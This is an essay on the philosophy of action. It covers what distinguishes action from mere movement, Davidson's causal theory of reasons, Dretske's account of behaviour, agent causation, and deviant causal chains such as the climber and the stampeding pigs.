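# What makes behaviour an action, and what makes a system a rational agent

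## What agents, actions and reasons are

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. The philosophy of action, which studies what this capacity consists in, has roots in Aristotle, but the modern discussion grew out of Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Both works concentrated on human beings, but philosophers now ask the same questions about animals, social groups and robots. The answers matter in practice because people explain and judge what someone does quite differently from what merely happens. The philosopher Luca Ferrero points out in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that it would be a mistake to dodge a dog that is chasing you as if it were a flying ball.

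*Philosophical Theories of Action*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describes two falls down the same stairs. Someone trips and tumbles to the bottom. Buster, who has watched the sympathy this attracts, then expertly throws himself down the same flight. Both falls look like accidents to an onlooker, but only Buster's is an action. The positions of the limbs cannot distinguish them, since a good enough performer could copy the accident exactly. Actions are also so varied that there is little hope of finding some other pattern of movement they all share.

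Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. On the common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as contested, some risings of an arm are actions and others are not (a sleeper's arm may go up because someone tickles it), and the task is to find what the actions involve besides the movement. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought it was a desire or act of will that causes the movement. Many recent philosophers say it is an intention, an answer that Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, considers too simple. Others doubt that raising an arm consists of the arm's rising plus some simpler item that one could describe separately. Even if they are right, an account of action still has to distinguish Buster from the person who tripped.

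A *movement* is any change in a body, or any output of a system, whatever caused it. *Behaviour* is movement or output that something inside the system produces. An *action* is what an agent does, as opposed to what merely happens to it or in it. The accidental tumble is a movement. A sneeze is behaviour, because the body produces it. It is not normally an action, because people do not normally start one at will, though Ferrero (2008) observes in *Action* that they can sometimes delay or hold one back.

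### Three contrasts

In a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else has agency, so agency is virtually everywhere. When fire burns a log, for example, the fire is active and the log is passive. The sun likewise acts on the skin it burns, and vinegar on the milk it curdles. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) argue in *Agents and Their Actions* that there are inanimate agents.

A cat stalking a bird is also active, but it acts in a sense that the fire does not. The obvious difference is that the cat's movements have a goal. If the bird hops to the left, the cat adjusts; if a fence is in the way, it tries to get round; and once it has the bird, it stops stalking. However, a physical system that drifts back to equilibrium after every disturbance also seems to persist, and Ferrero leaves open whether an outward pattern of correction is enough for a goal or whether the agent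 needs an inner representation of that goal.

People also do things intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle treats these acts as exercises of reason, which sets them apart from the acts of other animals. Anscombe picked them out by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason, a question that makes sense for someone knitting but not for someone who has slipped on ice. Not every tradition regards reasoned action as the highest kind. In the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, Butcher Ding seems to reach an effortless harmony with his work by ceasing to think about it.

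Confusing these contrasts leads to bad arguments. If a machine changes the world, it follows only that the machine is active, as fire is. A cat that cannot give its reasons may still act. A finer scale in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rises from involuntary behaviour through goal-directed activity and intentional action to the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. Whether an action is *voluntary* is a separate question. Buckareff (2016), reviewing John Hyman's book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, reports Hyman's complaint that philosophers have confused voluntary action both with intentional action and with action as such. For Hyman, a person does something voluntarily, roughly, if neither ignorance nor compulsion accounts for it. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint does so intentionally but not voluntarily.

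### Acting under a description

Suppose a man comes home in the dark, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a burglar. This example, adapted from Davidson, illustrates most of the basic terms.

The man has a *belief* that flipping the switch will turn on the light, and a *desire* for light. A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and it can be wrong, for example if the bulb has burned out. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the 1963 essay, Davidson (2001) uses the broader term "pro attitude", which covers urges, moral views, tastes and economic prejudices as well as ordinary wants. A person can want something in this sense without approving of it. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

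An *intention*, unlike a desire, settles what the person will do. Someone may spend years wanting clean teeth and believing that this requires a trip to the dentist, but they won't go until they intend to. Davidson at first hoped to explain intention through beliefs and desires, but later conceded that it was the hardest of these notions and perhaps the basic one.

A *reason* is what the agent sees in favour of the act. Davidson's "primary reason" consists of a pro attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. Other philosophers object that reasons are facts, such as the fact that the room is dark, rather than states of mind. The two usages can be compatible, since the states of mind can represent the facts or supposed facts. What a person takes to be a reason can explain the act even if it is false. If I step on your toes because I wrongly think you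 stepped on mine, my belief explains what I did but doesn't justify it.

Davidson holds that the man who flipped the switch did one thing, which can be described in four ways. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gave him no reason to alert a burglar he knew nothing about. What he did is therefore intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". In his 1971 essay "Agency", Davidson drew from this the test that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under some description.

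Spilling coffee illustrates the test. If I spill my coffee on purpose, the spilling is my action. If I tip out the cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, though I did not spill the coffee intentionally. If you jog my hand, I am not the agent, even though it is still true that I spilled the coffee. You cannot tell from the grammar of a sentence whether it describes an action, since "I contracted malaria" has the same form as "I drugged the sentry" but only the second describes one.

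The test also covers the person who tripped on the stairs while walking intentionally. Davidson considers a similar case, in which someone trips on a rug on the way to breakfast. The walker's intentional step caused the trip, so he did trip himself, and tripping himself was an unintentional action. But the trip was a separate event, an effect of the step, and was not an action. This fine distinction depends on how Davidson counts events. Alvin Goldman counted them differently, and treated alerting the burglar as a further act that flipping the switch "generates". Both agree that alerting the burglar is something the man did, because he did something else on purpose (Goldman's view) or did the same thing on purpose under another description (Davidson's).

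That shared point is half of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, which holds that action depends on intentional action and that intentional action is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory, or *causal theory of action*, adds that a movement is intentional because suitable mental states cause it in the right way. The conception and the theory should be judged separately, though people often accept or reject them together. Anscombe held the conception but denied that reasons are causes of this sort. Others explain an action by its goal and deny that this explanation is causal. An objection to mental causes therefore does not refute the claim that action depends on intention.

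Alvarez and Hyman reject this dependence, holding that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Hyman's later examples include murmuring in one's sleep. Buckareff doubts that such murmuring is an action, and the doubt seems fair, since it is hard to say how it differs from snoring. But if even one such example is correct, Davidson's test identifies a large class of actions and misses others, and it would be least reliable for creatures whose intentions are in question.

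### Two senses of "rational"

"Rational" can mean *able to act for reasons at all*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* is about this general capacity to settle by reflection what to do. The word can also mean *using that ability well*. Ralph Wedgwood uses it in this sense on the OUPblog when he discusses the traditional view that to think rationally is to think properly, as one should. A person who bets their savings on a horse is rational in the first sense but not the second. A fire is neither sensible nor foolish, because it can't act for reasons at all.

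A person can be irrational in more than one way. Suppose someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls this a failure of *coherence*: the attitudes clash, and an observer can tell that without knowing whether the shopping is a good idea. Belief in astrology is usually a different sort of failure, because the believer's attitudes may fit together but ignore the evidence. Both failures are possible only for someone who has attitudes such as beliefs and intentions.

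A *rational agent* is an agent whose reasons produce its actions and which is subject to standards of coherence, though it can still make mistakes. A *minimal agent* acts towards goals but need not reason, plan or reflect. Ferrero suggests that a dog chasing a stranger may well have reasons for the chase, but it does not recognise them as reasons, and nobody can sensibly ask it to justify itself. Whether the dog can still count as a rational agent depends on how much recognition acting for a reason requires, which philosophers disagree about. The word "intentional" also has weaker and stronger senses. In a weak sense, it means only goal-directed, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal. In a strong sense, it also requires planning, knowledge of one's own aims and a willingness to give reasons.

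Some philosophers have proposed that a capacity is rational if Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to some of its exercises. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, raises the difficulty that the question applies to any intentional action, including walking, so the proposal may count far too many capacities as rational.

### Criterion and evidence

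Evidence of agency is different from what makes something an action or an agent, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection but is not what makes it an infection. If Buster glanced round for an audience before he fell, the glance is good evidence that he staged the fall. But the glance does not make the fall an action, and he could have staged it without looking. A person who is unconscious for an hour shows no sign of agency but still has the capacity for it.

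Signs can also suggest agency where there is none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily describe moving shapes in an animation as wanting and intending things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Daniel Dennett ties the ascription of beliefs, desires and agency to predictive success, which makes the evidence for agency very close to the criterion for it. Most defenders of the causal theory are realists, who require that the system really contain the right inner states, with the right contents. For them, successful prediction is never enough by itself. Kim Sterelny's work gives a reason for this: an explanation that credits an animal with a desire, which represents something, sometimes has an equally good rival that mentions only a drive, which need not represent anything, and behaviour that fits both explanations can't show which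 is correct.

### Six hard cases

When an experimenter pushes a rat across its cage, the rat is not acting, just as a person is not acting when someone else moves their arm. The rat may still be an agent, meaning a creature that can act. If it walks back and presses a lever for food, the pressing is behaviour, but it is an open question whether the rat presses because it values the food or merely from habit.

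A thermostat responds to its surroundings and corrects departures from a set temperature, switching the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. We can predict its behaviour quite well by pretending that it wants the room at twenty degrees. If that is enough for agency, a thermostat is an agent.

Harry Frankfurt used the example of a spider, which directs its own legs as it walks. Hyman thinks spiders do things that look intentional, and counts this against giving intentions a central role in action. Buckareff replies that something in the spider may function as an intention even if the spider never represents it as one.

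A committee that votes to close a school has procedures for reaching a decision and acting on it, and it can give reasons in its minutes. But its members cast the votes, and their reasons for voting as they did may have little in common.

A game-playing program compares the available moves and makes the one with the highest score. Its choices may be more consistent than any human player's, but they concern only one board, and its designers specified the goal of winning.

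A language model with tools is a program that generates text, some of which operates other software to run a search, edit a file or send a message. Unlike the rat, the thermostat and the spider, it will usually produce an answer in the form of a reason when asked "Why?". But that answer is also generated text, and it doesn't settle whether the stated reason helped produce the earlier output.

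## Movement that comes from inside the system

When an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw may rise along the same path as when the rat lifts it. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that the rat behaves only if the cause of the movement is inside the rat. McAdam traces this idea to Aristotle in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (2007), since Aristotle observed that an action has its origin within the agent.

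Dretske defined behaviour as a process in which an internal state or event, C, causes a movement, M. When a rat raises its paw, M is the rising of the paw, and the rat's behaviour is C's causing M. Strictly, the movement is the product of the behaviour, though calling the movement behaviour too is usually harmless. The definition also covers snoring, blinking and breathing. Dretske counted behaviour as action only when C consists of the agent's reasons.

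### Triggering and structuring causes

Suppose you are sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door suddenly opens. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use this example to explain Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause. The *triggering cause* set the movement off: the rising temperature bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. You would probably still want to know why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps your friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led to the wiring is the *structuring cause*. It explains why the internal cause, C, produces this movement, M, rather than some other movement or none.

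When a rat presses a lever because a light comes on, its behaviour has both a triggering cause and a structuring cause. The light triggers the process by producing a perceptual state in the rat, and that state moves the paw. The structuring cause is the rat's training, during which pressing the lever brought food only while the light was on. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Whether a cause counts as triggering or structuring depends on which effect we want to explain. Ludwig points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) that whoever connected a thermostat to a heater supplied a structuring cause of the heater's coming on, but also a triggering cause of the connection.

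Dretske wanted to protect ordinary explanations of what people do, such as that someone walked to the kitchen for a beer because they were thirsty, from the worry that a complete account of nerves and muscles would leave thirst nothing to explain. He argued that neuroscience describes the trigger and the mechanism, while the person's reasons help explain why the mechanism is structured as it is, because of what the internal state C indicated about the world when the person was learning.

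Ludwig objects that we could cite someone's reasons to explain their behaviour even if they had existed for only five minutes and had no past learning. He adds that a belief is not tied to a single movement. Someone who believes you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. These objections count against treating reasons as structuring causes, but we can still ask both questions about the garage door.

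### Why an inner cause is not enough

A heartbeat has an inner cause, since cells in the heart set its rhythm. Like the release of bile, it also adapts to changing conditions in ways that serve the animal. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) points out that we can explain such processes without attributing thoughts about the world to anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, adds that a heart can perform its function well or badly and still not be an agent. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, calls the heart an agent because it pumps blood, using the word in the broad sense in which fire is also an agent, but it doesn't follow that the heart's owner is performing an action.

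Reflexes pass Dretske's test as well. If I move my hand suddenly towards your face, I trigger your blink, but your nervous system produces it. So the blink, like a sneeze, is behaviour but not an action. The same can be true of more complex movements. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that makes elaborate movements they do not intend and cannot inhibit. They feel that the hand has a mind of its own, and some hold it down with the other hand, but the cause of the movements is inside them.

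Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state of the plant must track the season and bring about the change, but Butlin finds it unappealing to call the plant an agent. Dretske excluded it by requiring that an agent learn the connection between the internal cause C and the movement M. In *Are Plants Cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reject the view that plants respond only in fixed ways to present conditions, and argue that plant behaviour is in many ways like that of animals. If Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are right, some plants may pass stricter tests than Dretske's definition of behaviour, but they would pass because they respond flexibly, not because the cause is inside them.

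A wind-up toy car is perhaps the plainest counterexample. Once someone has wound it and put it down, the spring inside turns the wheels, so C causes M. Getting its energy from a person's hand can't be what disqualifies the car, because a rat also gets its energy from outside, from food. A better explanation is that nothing in the car controls what the spring does, so the car will run off the edge of a table just as it runs across the floor. The car can also, at most, move itself. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that agency belongs to living systems because their organisation lets them change themselves as well as move themselves.

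A cause under an animal's skin does not always count as inside the system. McAdam imagines that his terrier, Scooter, swallows an electrode that sends signals to the dog's motor cortex and makes his tail wag. Scooter is not the one wagging his tail, even though the cause of the movement is inside his body. Dretske's definition excludes this case because it requires the cause to be a proper or integral part of the system.

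McAdam argues that this requirement is still too weak. He describes a robot in which the part that prevents overheating malfunctions, disengages the motor control and starts driving the robot about. By luck, the robot moves just as it would have anyway. The faulty part belongs to the robot, but it lacks the usual connections to the robot's sensors, and the luck will not last. McAdam's first answer is that a system moves itself when the cause is the part whose function is to produce movements that serve the functions of the whole. This rules out accidental inner causes such as the faulty part. But, as he recognises, other parts of an agent, such as the heart, also produce movements that serve the whole, so the answer does not show which of the remaining movements are actions.

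### Does "inside" depend on what we notice?

When an animal moves in response to something, the movement has causes both inside and outside the animal. Lockery and Stich therefore state Dretske's criterion in terms of the *salient* cause, the one that stands out, which can depend on who is asking. If a car backfires and a horse bolts, the rider may blame the noise, while a trainer who saw the other horses stand still may blame the horse's nerves. It would be strange if whether the bolting counted as behaviour depended on which of them we asked.

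The difference between the two rats does not depend on this. An experimenter could lift a dead rat's paw in the same way, but no light will get a dead rat to press a lever. A living rat, though, might have struggled and kept its paw down, so the paw's rising also depends on the rat's inner state. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* separates *dependence*, in which one event would not have happened without another, from *production*, in which one event brings about another through a connected chain. The lifted paw may depend on the rat's staying calm, but the experimenter's hand produces the movement. If we read Dretske's criterion as being about production, it gives the right answer whichever cause we notice.

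Some cases are still mixed. If someone shoves you on a bus and you step quickly to keep your balance, the shove and your nervous system each produce part of your movement.

### The agent as the cause

McAdam describes a worry that remains even if the right inner part causes the movement. Suppose Mia throws a baseball to the catcher to get a runner out, and we explain this by saying that her desire and her belief caused her arm to move. Mia may then seem to be only the place where these events happened, and not someone who did anything. Richard Taylor held that a person is never identical with an event or state inside them, so if a person really causes something, no such event or state can be its real cause. Defenders of the causal theory reply that Mia's throwing just is her arm's moving because of those states, so she doesn't have to do anything more.

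Taylor and Roderick Chisholm both defended *agent causation*, the view that the agent, and not merely an event in the agent, causes something to happen. Chisholm's *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) starts from Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The staff's movement causes the stone's movement, so one event causes another. But Chisholm held that the series begins with the man himself causing an event in his brain. He proposed this to explain how people can be responsible for what they do. They seem not to be responsible if earlier events determine their actions, because they could not have done otherwise, or if nothing causes their actions, because the actions then happen by chance.

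In *Agents and Their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman accept that agents cause things but deny that they cause their own actions. They argue that if an action were an event that the agent causes, we would have to say whether causing that event is another action. If it is, the agent must have caused that action too, and so on, so anyone who raises an arm performs infinitely many actions. If it is not, we need a principle for deciding which causings are actions, and they find none that works. They conclude that an action is the agent's *causing* of an event, not an event that the agent causes. When I raise my arm, I cause my arm's rising, which they call the *result* of my action, but I do not cause my raising of it. The phrase "bodily movement" obscures this difference because it can mean either the rising or the raising.

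David Lewis describes a related puzzle in *Causation*. Raising an arm seems to be a process that starts in the brain, runs through the nerves and muscles, and ends with the arm's rising. But it also seems to cause the arm to rise, and it is odd for a process to cause its own last stage. Dretske identifies behaviour with the whole process. Alvarez and Hyman deny that actions are events at all, which leaves the timing of actions somewhat vague. If a queen poisons a king in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Horsholm on Thursday, their direct answer to when and where she killed him is "last week in Denmark".

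C. D. Broad objected that agent causation leaves the timing of actions unexplained. A man exists all morning, so his existence can't explain why his arm rises at 10:15 rather than at 10:14. A change in him might explain it, but a change is an event. Davidson objected that if we already know that someone raised their arm, we learn nothing more from hearing that they caused it to rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Randolph Clarke's worry that a thing has its causal powers because of its properties, so causation by things may really be causation by events.

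Alvarez and Hyman can answer much of this, because they do not claim that the agent replaces the events. Chemists can describe the events by which an acid corrodes metal, but nobody concludes that the acid did not corrode it. Similarly, events in my brain explain how I am able to raise my arm, and they can explain why it rose when it did. I think this is a good reply to Broad, but it gives the event theorist most of what they wanted, since all the detail now comes from events. It is useful to know that I raised my arm and the experimenter did not, but this doesn't tell us what my raising it consists in.

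Theories that appeal only to events also have a gap. Someone can lie in bed wanting to get up, believing it is time and even intending to do it, and still not move. Keil notes in *How Do We Ever Get Up?* that every mental state philosophers have proposed as the immediate cause of action can occur without the action. He argues that no link is missing, because the onset of a desire can cause an action without guaranteeing it. Other philosophers hold that action starts with an act of will that nothing causes. This is hard to believe if acts of will take place in the brain, since events in the brain have causes.

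### Determinism and the power to refrain

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that the power to produce an effect implies the power not to produce it. Helen Steward develops a similar idea in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). For her, an agent has a *two-way power* to move or refrain from moving, and by acting it settles something that was open until then. A stone has no such power, since it can't refrain from falling when you drop it. Steward thinks many animals have it, so it does not require moral responsibility or reflection. *Determinism* is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, Steward argues, nothing is ever open for an agent to settle, so there are no actions.

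But determinism would apply equally to the rat that lifts its paw and to the rat whose paw an experimenter lifts. The chain of causes runs through the rat's own control of its limbs only in the first case, and this is true even if events long before the rat's birth fixed both chains. In Hyman's example, one man frogmarches another. The victim is passive in relation to the first man's action, but he is also the agent of his own steps. Agent and patient are therefore roles that someone can have at the same time.

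Steward could reply that this preserves only the sense in which fire is active, and that an animal's actions also require the power to refrain. Whether determinism rules out that power depends on what it involves. A cat crouching near a bird may wait or pounce, depending on what the bird does and how hungry the cat is. If this kind of control is enough, the cat could have the power in a deterministic world, but determinism rules it out if a cat that pounces must have been able to wait given exactly the same past. The stricter requirement may matter for responsibility, which was Chisholm's concern. But Steward would need a further argument to show that a cat that doesn't meet it is as passive as a cat that someone has thrown.

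### Acting without moving

Refraining is hard to fit into Dretske's definition, because there can be an internal cause (C) without a movement (M). Hyman accepts that you can hold your breath voluntarily, intentionally and according to a plan, and that in the right context people might well call this an action. He still excludes it, because he defines action as causing change and you are preventing change. He presents this definition as a deliberate simplification of ordinary thought. By Davidson's test, holding your breath intentionally is an action, since he holds that people are the agents of whatever they do intentionally.

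Davidson's answer fits better with the idea that an action is what an agent does rather than what merely happens to it. A soldier standing at attention must suppress the urge to scratch, and a chess player who keeps a hand off a tempting piece may exercise more control than one who grabs it. We can allow for such cases by asking whether something in the agent controls *whether* M occurs, instead of requiring that M occur. Refraining can also have effects, at least in Hall's sense of dependence. If the player wins because the piece stayed where it was, the win depends on the player not having moved it.

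A person can fail to move without refraining from moving. Alvarez and Hyman discuss a cook who burns a sauce by forgetting to take it off the heat. The burning depends on what the cook failed to do, but forgetting is not an action. If the cook instead remembers the sauce and leaves it on the heat to spite a guest, the cook is leaving it there for a reason, even though the cook may stand just as still and the sauce will burn in the same way.

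## Action as movement caused by reasons

A cook who lets a sauce burn out of spite acts for a reason. If the cook dislikes the guest and would be glad to spoil the dinner, but simply forgets the pan, he also has a reason to let the sauce burn, but he does not act for that reason. Davidson argued in his 1963 essay that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action.

This answer was unfashionable. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn that consensus.

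### How a reason explains an action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. His primary reason is his desire for a haircut together with his belief that he can get one at Gus's. The belief has to be about how to satisfy the desire. If Larry wanted a haircut but believed only that the walk to Gus's was good exercise, that desire and belief would not explain why he went.

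A primary reason justifies the action, but only in a sense that Davidson calls "somewhat anaemic". It shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, which can be true even of a poisoning. People usually mention only the desire or only the belief when they give their reason. Someone who says they are pulling up weeds because they want a beautiful lawn needn't add that they think weeding will help.

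Now suppose that Gus also sells cream soda, and that Larry wants a bottle and knows he can get one there. This desire and belief would justify the same trip, but Larry went only for the haircut. Since both reasons justify the trip, justification can't explain why he acted on one and not the other. According to Davidson, the difference is that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference between a reason the agent merely had and the reason the agent acted on. Philosophers now call this *Davidson's challenge*.

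Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises an arm, and we understand what the movement was once we learn that the driver was signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but pointed out that the driver could be approaching a turn, know that a signal was required, and still raise an arm for another reason, such as waving to a friend. Calling the movement "signalling" therefore explains it only if we already assume that the driver raised the arm *because* of the turn.

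### Can reasons be causes?

Melden argued that reasons cannot cause actions. Following David Hume, he held that a cause and its effect must be logically distinct. But a driver counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if she intends to signal one, so the intention and the action are logically connected. Melden concluded that the intention could not cause the action.

This *logical connection argument* fails because logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the things described. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the sun does cause sunburn. We can create a logical connection between any cause and its effect by redescribing the cause. If a spark caused a fire, we can call the spark "the cause of the fire". It is then trivial that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark still caused it.

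Another worry is that desires and beliefs are states, whereas we usually expect causes to be events. Larry might have wanted a haircut for weeks before getting one. But we also say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, even if the defect had been there for years, and assume that some event, such as a heavy load, triggered the collapse. Davidson says that in the driver's case this event was noticing the turn. In Larry's case, it may have been seeing himself in a mirror.

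Causes seem to imply general laws, but there is no strict law that people who want haircuts go to barbers. Davidson replied that some law must cover the cause and its effect, but it need not use the words we use to describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects page 5 of one newspaper with page 13 of another, but the hurricane still causes the catastrophe. Similarly, the law that covers Larry's trip may be about neurons or chemistry and not mention haircuts.

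### Goals instead of causes

Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, defends the reply he and Scott Sehon developed to Davidson's challenge. On their *teleological* view, we explain an action by the goal the agent directed it at, and this explanation does not implicitly cite a cause. To find the goal, we ask what the agent would have done if things had been different. For example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would still have eaten it if it had been healthy but bland, but not if it had been delicious but unhealthy, she ate it for her health.

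Such questions need care. Suppose Larry went to Gus's for a haircut, but would have gone for the soda if he hadn't needed a haircut. Then the haircut was his reason for going, even though he wouldn't otherwise have stayed at home. Löhrer's example suggests a better question, which is whether the person would have gone somewhere else if his reason had required it. Löhrer goes to a café to meet his friends, and he would have gone to the cinema instead if meeting them had required it. In the same way, if Gus had moved his chair across the street and left the soda behind, Larry would have crossed the street.

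A defender of Davidson can accept all this and say that Larry would have crossed the street because his desire for a haircut caused him to go out. Löhrer thinks the claim that Larry would have crossed is made true by a basic fact, that Larry directed his behaviour towards a haircut, which does not consist in anything causal. He calls the result a stalemate. He adds that we cannot use Davidson's theory to find out which reason was the real one, since nobody can observe the causal chain from a desire to a trip. Causal theorists have to work out people's reasons from their behaviour and circumstances, just as he does. This is true, but it concerns our evidence, whereas Davidson was asking what makes one reason the real one.

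The teleological method may also credit people with better motives than they had. Under Sehon's rules, we look for the most valuable goal the action could serve, given the agent's outlook and circumstances. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner would prefer to believe that the motive was mercy, and may be wrong. If so, we would make the same mistake by choosing the better goal. Löhrer can reply that we should also consider everything else we know about the poisoner, and what this person would have done if Charles had been in no pain. This is good advice, but following it means correcting the rule about value.

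Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that opponents of the causal theory have met Davidson's challenge and gives them a different one. People regularly do what they have reason to do. This is unsurprising if their reasons tend to cause their actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't. George Wilson, another teleologist, treated it as fundamental that agents would not act without some objective in view. Capraru finds this unsatisfactory, and it does seem to restate the pattern rather than explain it. The argument from coincidence is a better argument for causes than the one from the barber's shop. However, Capraru separates the claim that reasons cause actions from the stronger claim that causation is what makes a reason the one the agent acted on. The argument mainly supports the weaker claim, which is not enough for the causal theory of action.

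### The right cause by the wrong route

In its simplest form, the theory is that a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it. Davidson himself supplied the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief justify loosening his grip, in the thin sense, and they cause it to loosen. Yet he didn't loosen it intentionally, and letting go was not an action.

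In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses by a long way. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here the man clearly acts, since he fires the gun on purpose. But he does not kill his victim intentionally, even though his intention to kill leads to the death. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, doubts that the man kills the victim at all, because the pigs do.

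These are *deviant causal chains*, in which the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way. The climber's case is one of *basic* deviance, because the chain goes wrong before there is any action, while the case of the pigs is one of *consequential* deviance, because the chain goes wrong after the action. The full theory includes the words "in the right way" to exclude such cases, but the phrase is of little use without an explanation of which way is right.

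Alfred Mele suggested that the intention must be the *proximate* cause of the movement, with nothing of the wrong kind in between, such as the climber's nervousness. He imagined agents with an implant that blocks signals to the muscles that come from nervousness and passes on only those that come straight from an intention. These agents could never drop anyone the way the climber does. Löhrer objects that nervousness doesn't always stop a movement from being an action. An athlete's intention to win may cause excitement that the athlete needs in order to perform so well. Perhaps the excitement only strengthens a command to the muscles that the intention has already caused, whereas the climber's intention never causes one. But every intention works through a series of events in the brain, nerves and muscles, so we still need to know which of these are of the right kind. The proposal also doesn't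 help with the pigs, because even when a bullet kills its target as planned, several steps come between the intention and the death.

Markus Schlosser tried to identify the proper route by requiring that the intention cause the movement in virtue of its *content*, meaning what it is an intention to do. He argued that nervousness has no content, so the climber's intention cannot act through it in this way. Di Nucci rejects this step because the thought of dropping a man makes the climber nervous, and a thought about lunch would not have had the same effect.

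A more promising idea is that an intentional movement must be *sensitive* to changes in the situation. Someone letting go on purpose would open their hand wider if the rope were sticky, and would reach for the latch if they found the rope fastened to their hips. The panicking climber would do neither, and the pigs would not have changed course if the victim had moved. The sensitivity has to concern *how* the movement unfolds, not just whether it happens, because even the climber's accident depended in one way on what he believed. If he had known about the latch, he would have seen that letting go was useless and might never have panicked.

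Löhrer asks nearly the same questions about the café. Causal theorists and teleologists thus largely agree about how someone who acts for a reason would respond to changes, but disagree about what explains it. Harry Frankfurt built a separate account on the same idea. His account depends on whether the agent guides the movement while it is under way, rather than on what came before it.

Sensitivity may not be enough when a second agent is involved. In Di Nucci's example, Ian shoots at Jen, and halfway to her an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet and steers it where Ian meant it to go. If the superhero would have followed any plan of Ian's, Jen's death is sensitive to Ian's intention, but only because the superhero is controlling the bullet. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

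David Armstrong proposed that the events must match the agent's plan, at least roughly. The man with the gun expected the trigger to fire the gun, the bullet to hit the victim and the wound to kill him, and his plan did not include the pigs. The same condition explains why a nephew does not kill his uncle intentionally if he is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle.

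But it is unclear how detailed a plan is. Di Nucci imagines that the bullet hits a bulletproof vest and knocks the victim onto a sharp knife. We could say that the gunman meant the bullet itself to kill, but other accidents could still fit that description, and ruling out each one would leave us crediting people with plans more detailed than anyone has. A defender could reply that the word "roughly" allows for this, and that plans are vague because intentional action is. Cases in which everything matches are more damaging. Ian's bullet followed his plan exactly. The climber's idea was to get rid of the other man by loosening his hold, and that is what happened. Davidson saw that adding a desire to loosen his hold here and now would not help, because that desire could unnerve the climber too.

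The requirement that events match the agent's plan therefore works best for the pigs case, and the sensitivity requirement works best for the climber. Several causal theorists have combined the two, but there is still no agreed solution. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his later suggestion that the theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. If so, the climber does not refute it, because his case shows only that being caused by a desire is not enough to make a movement an action.

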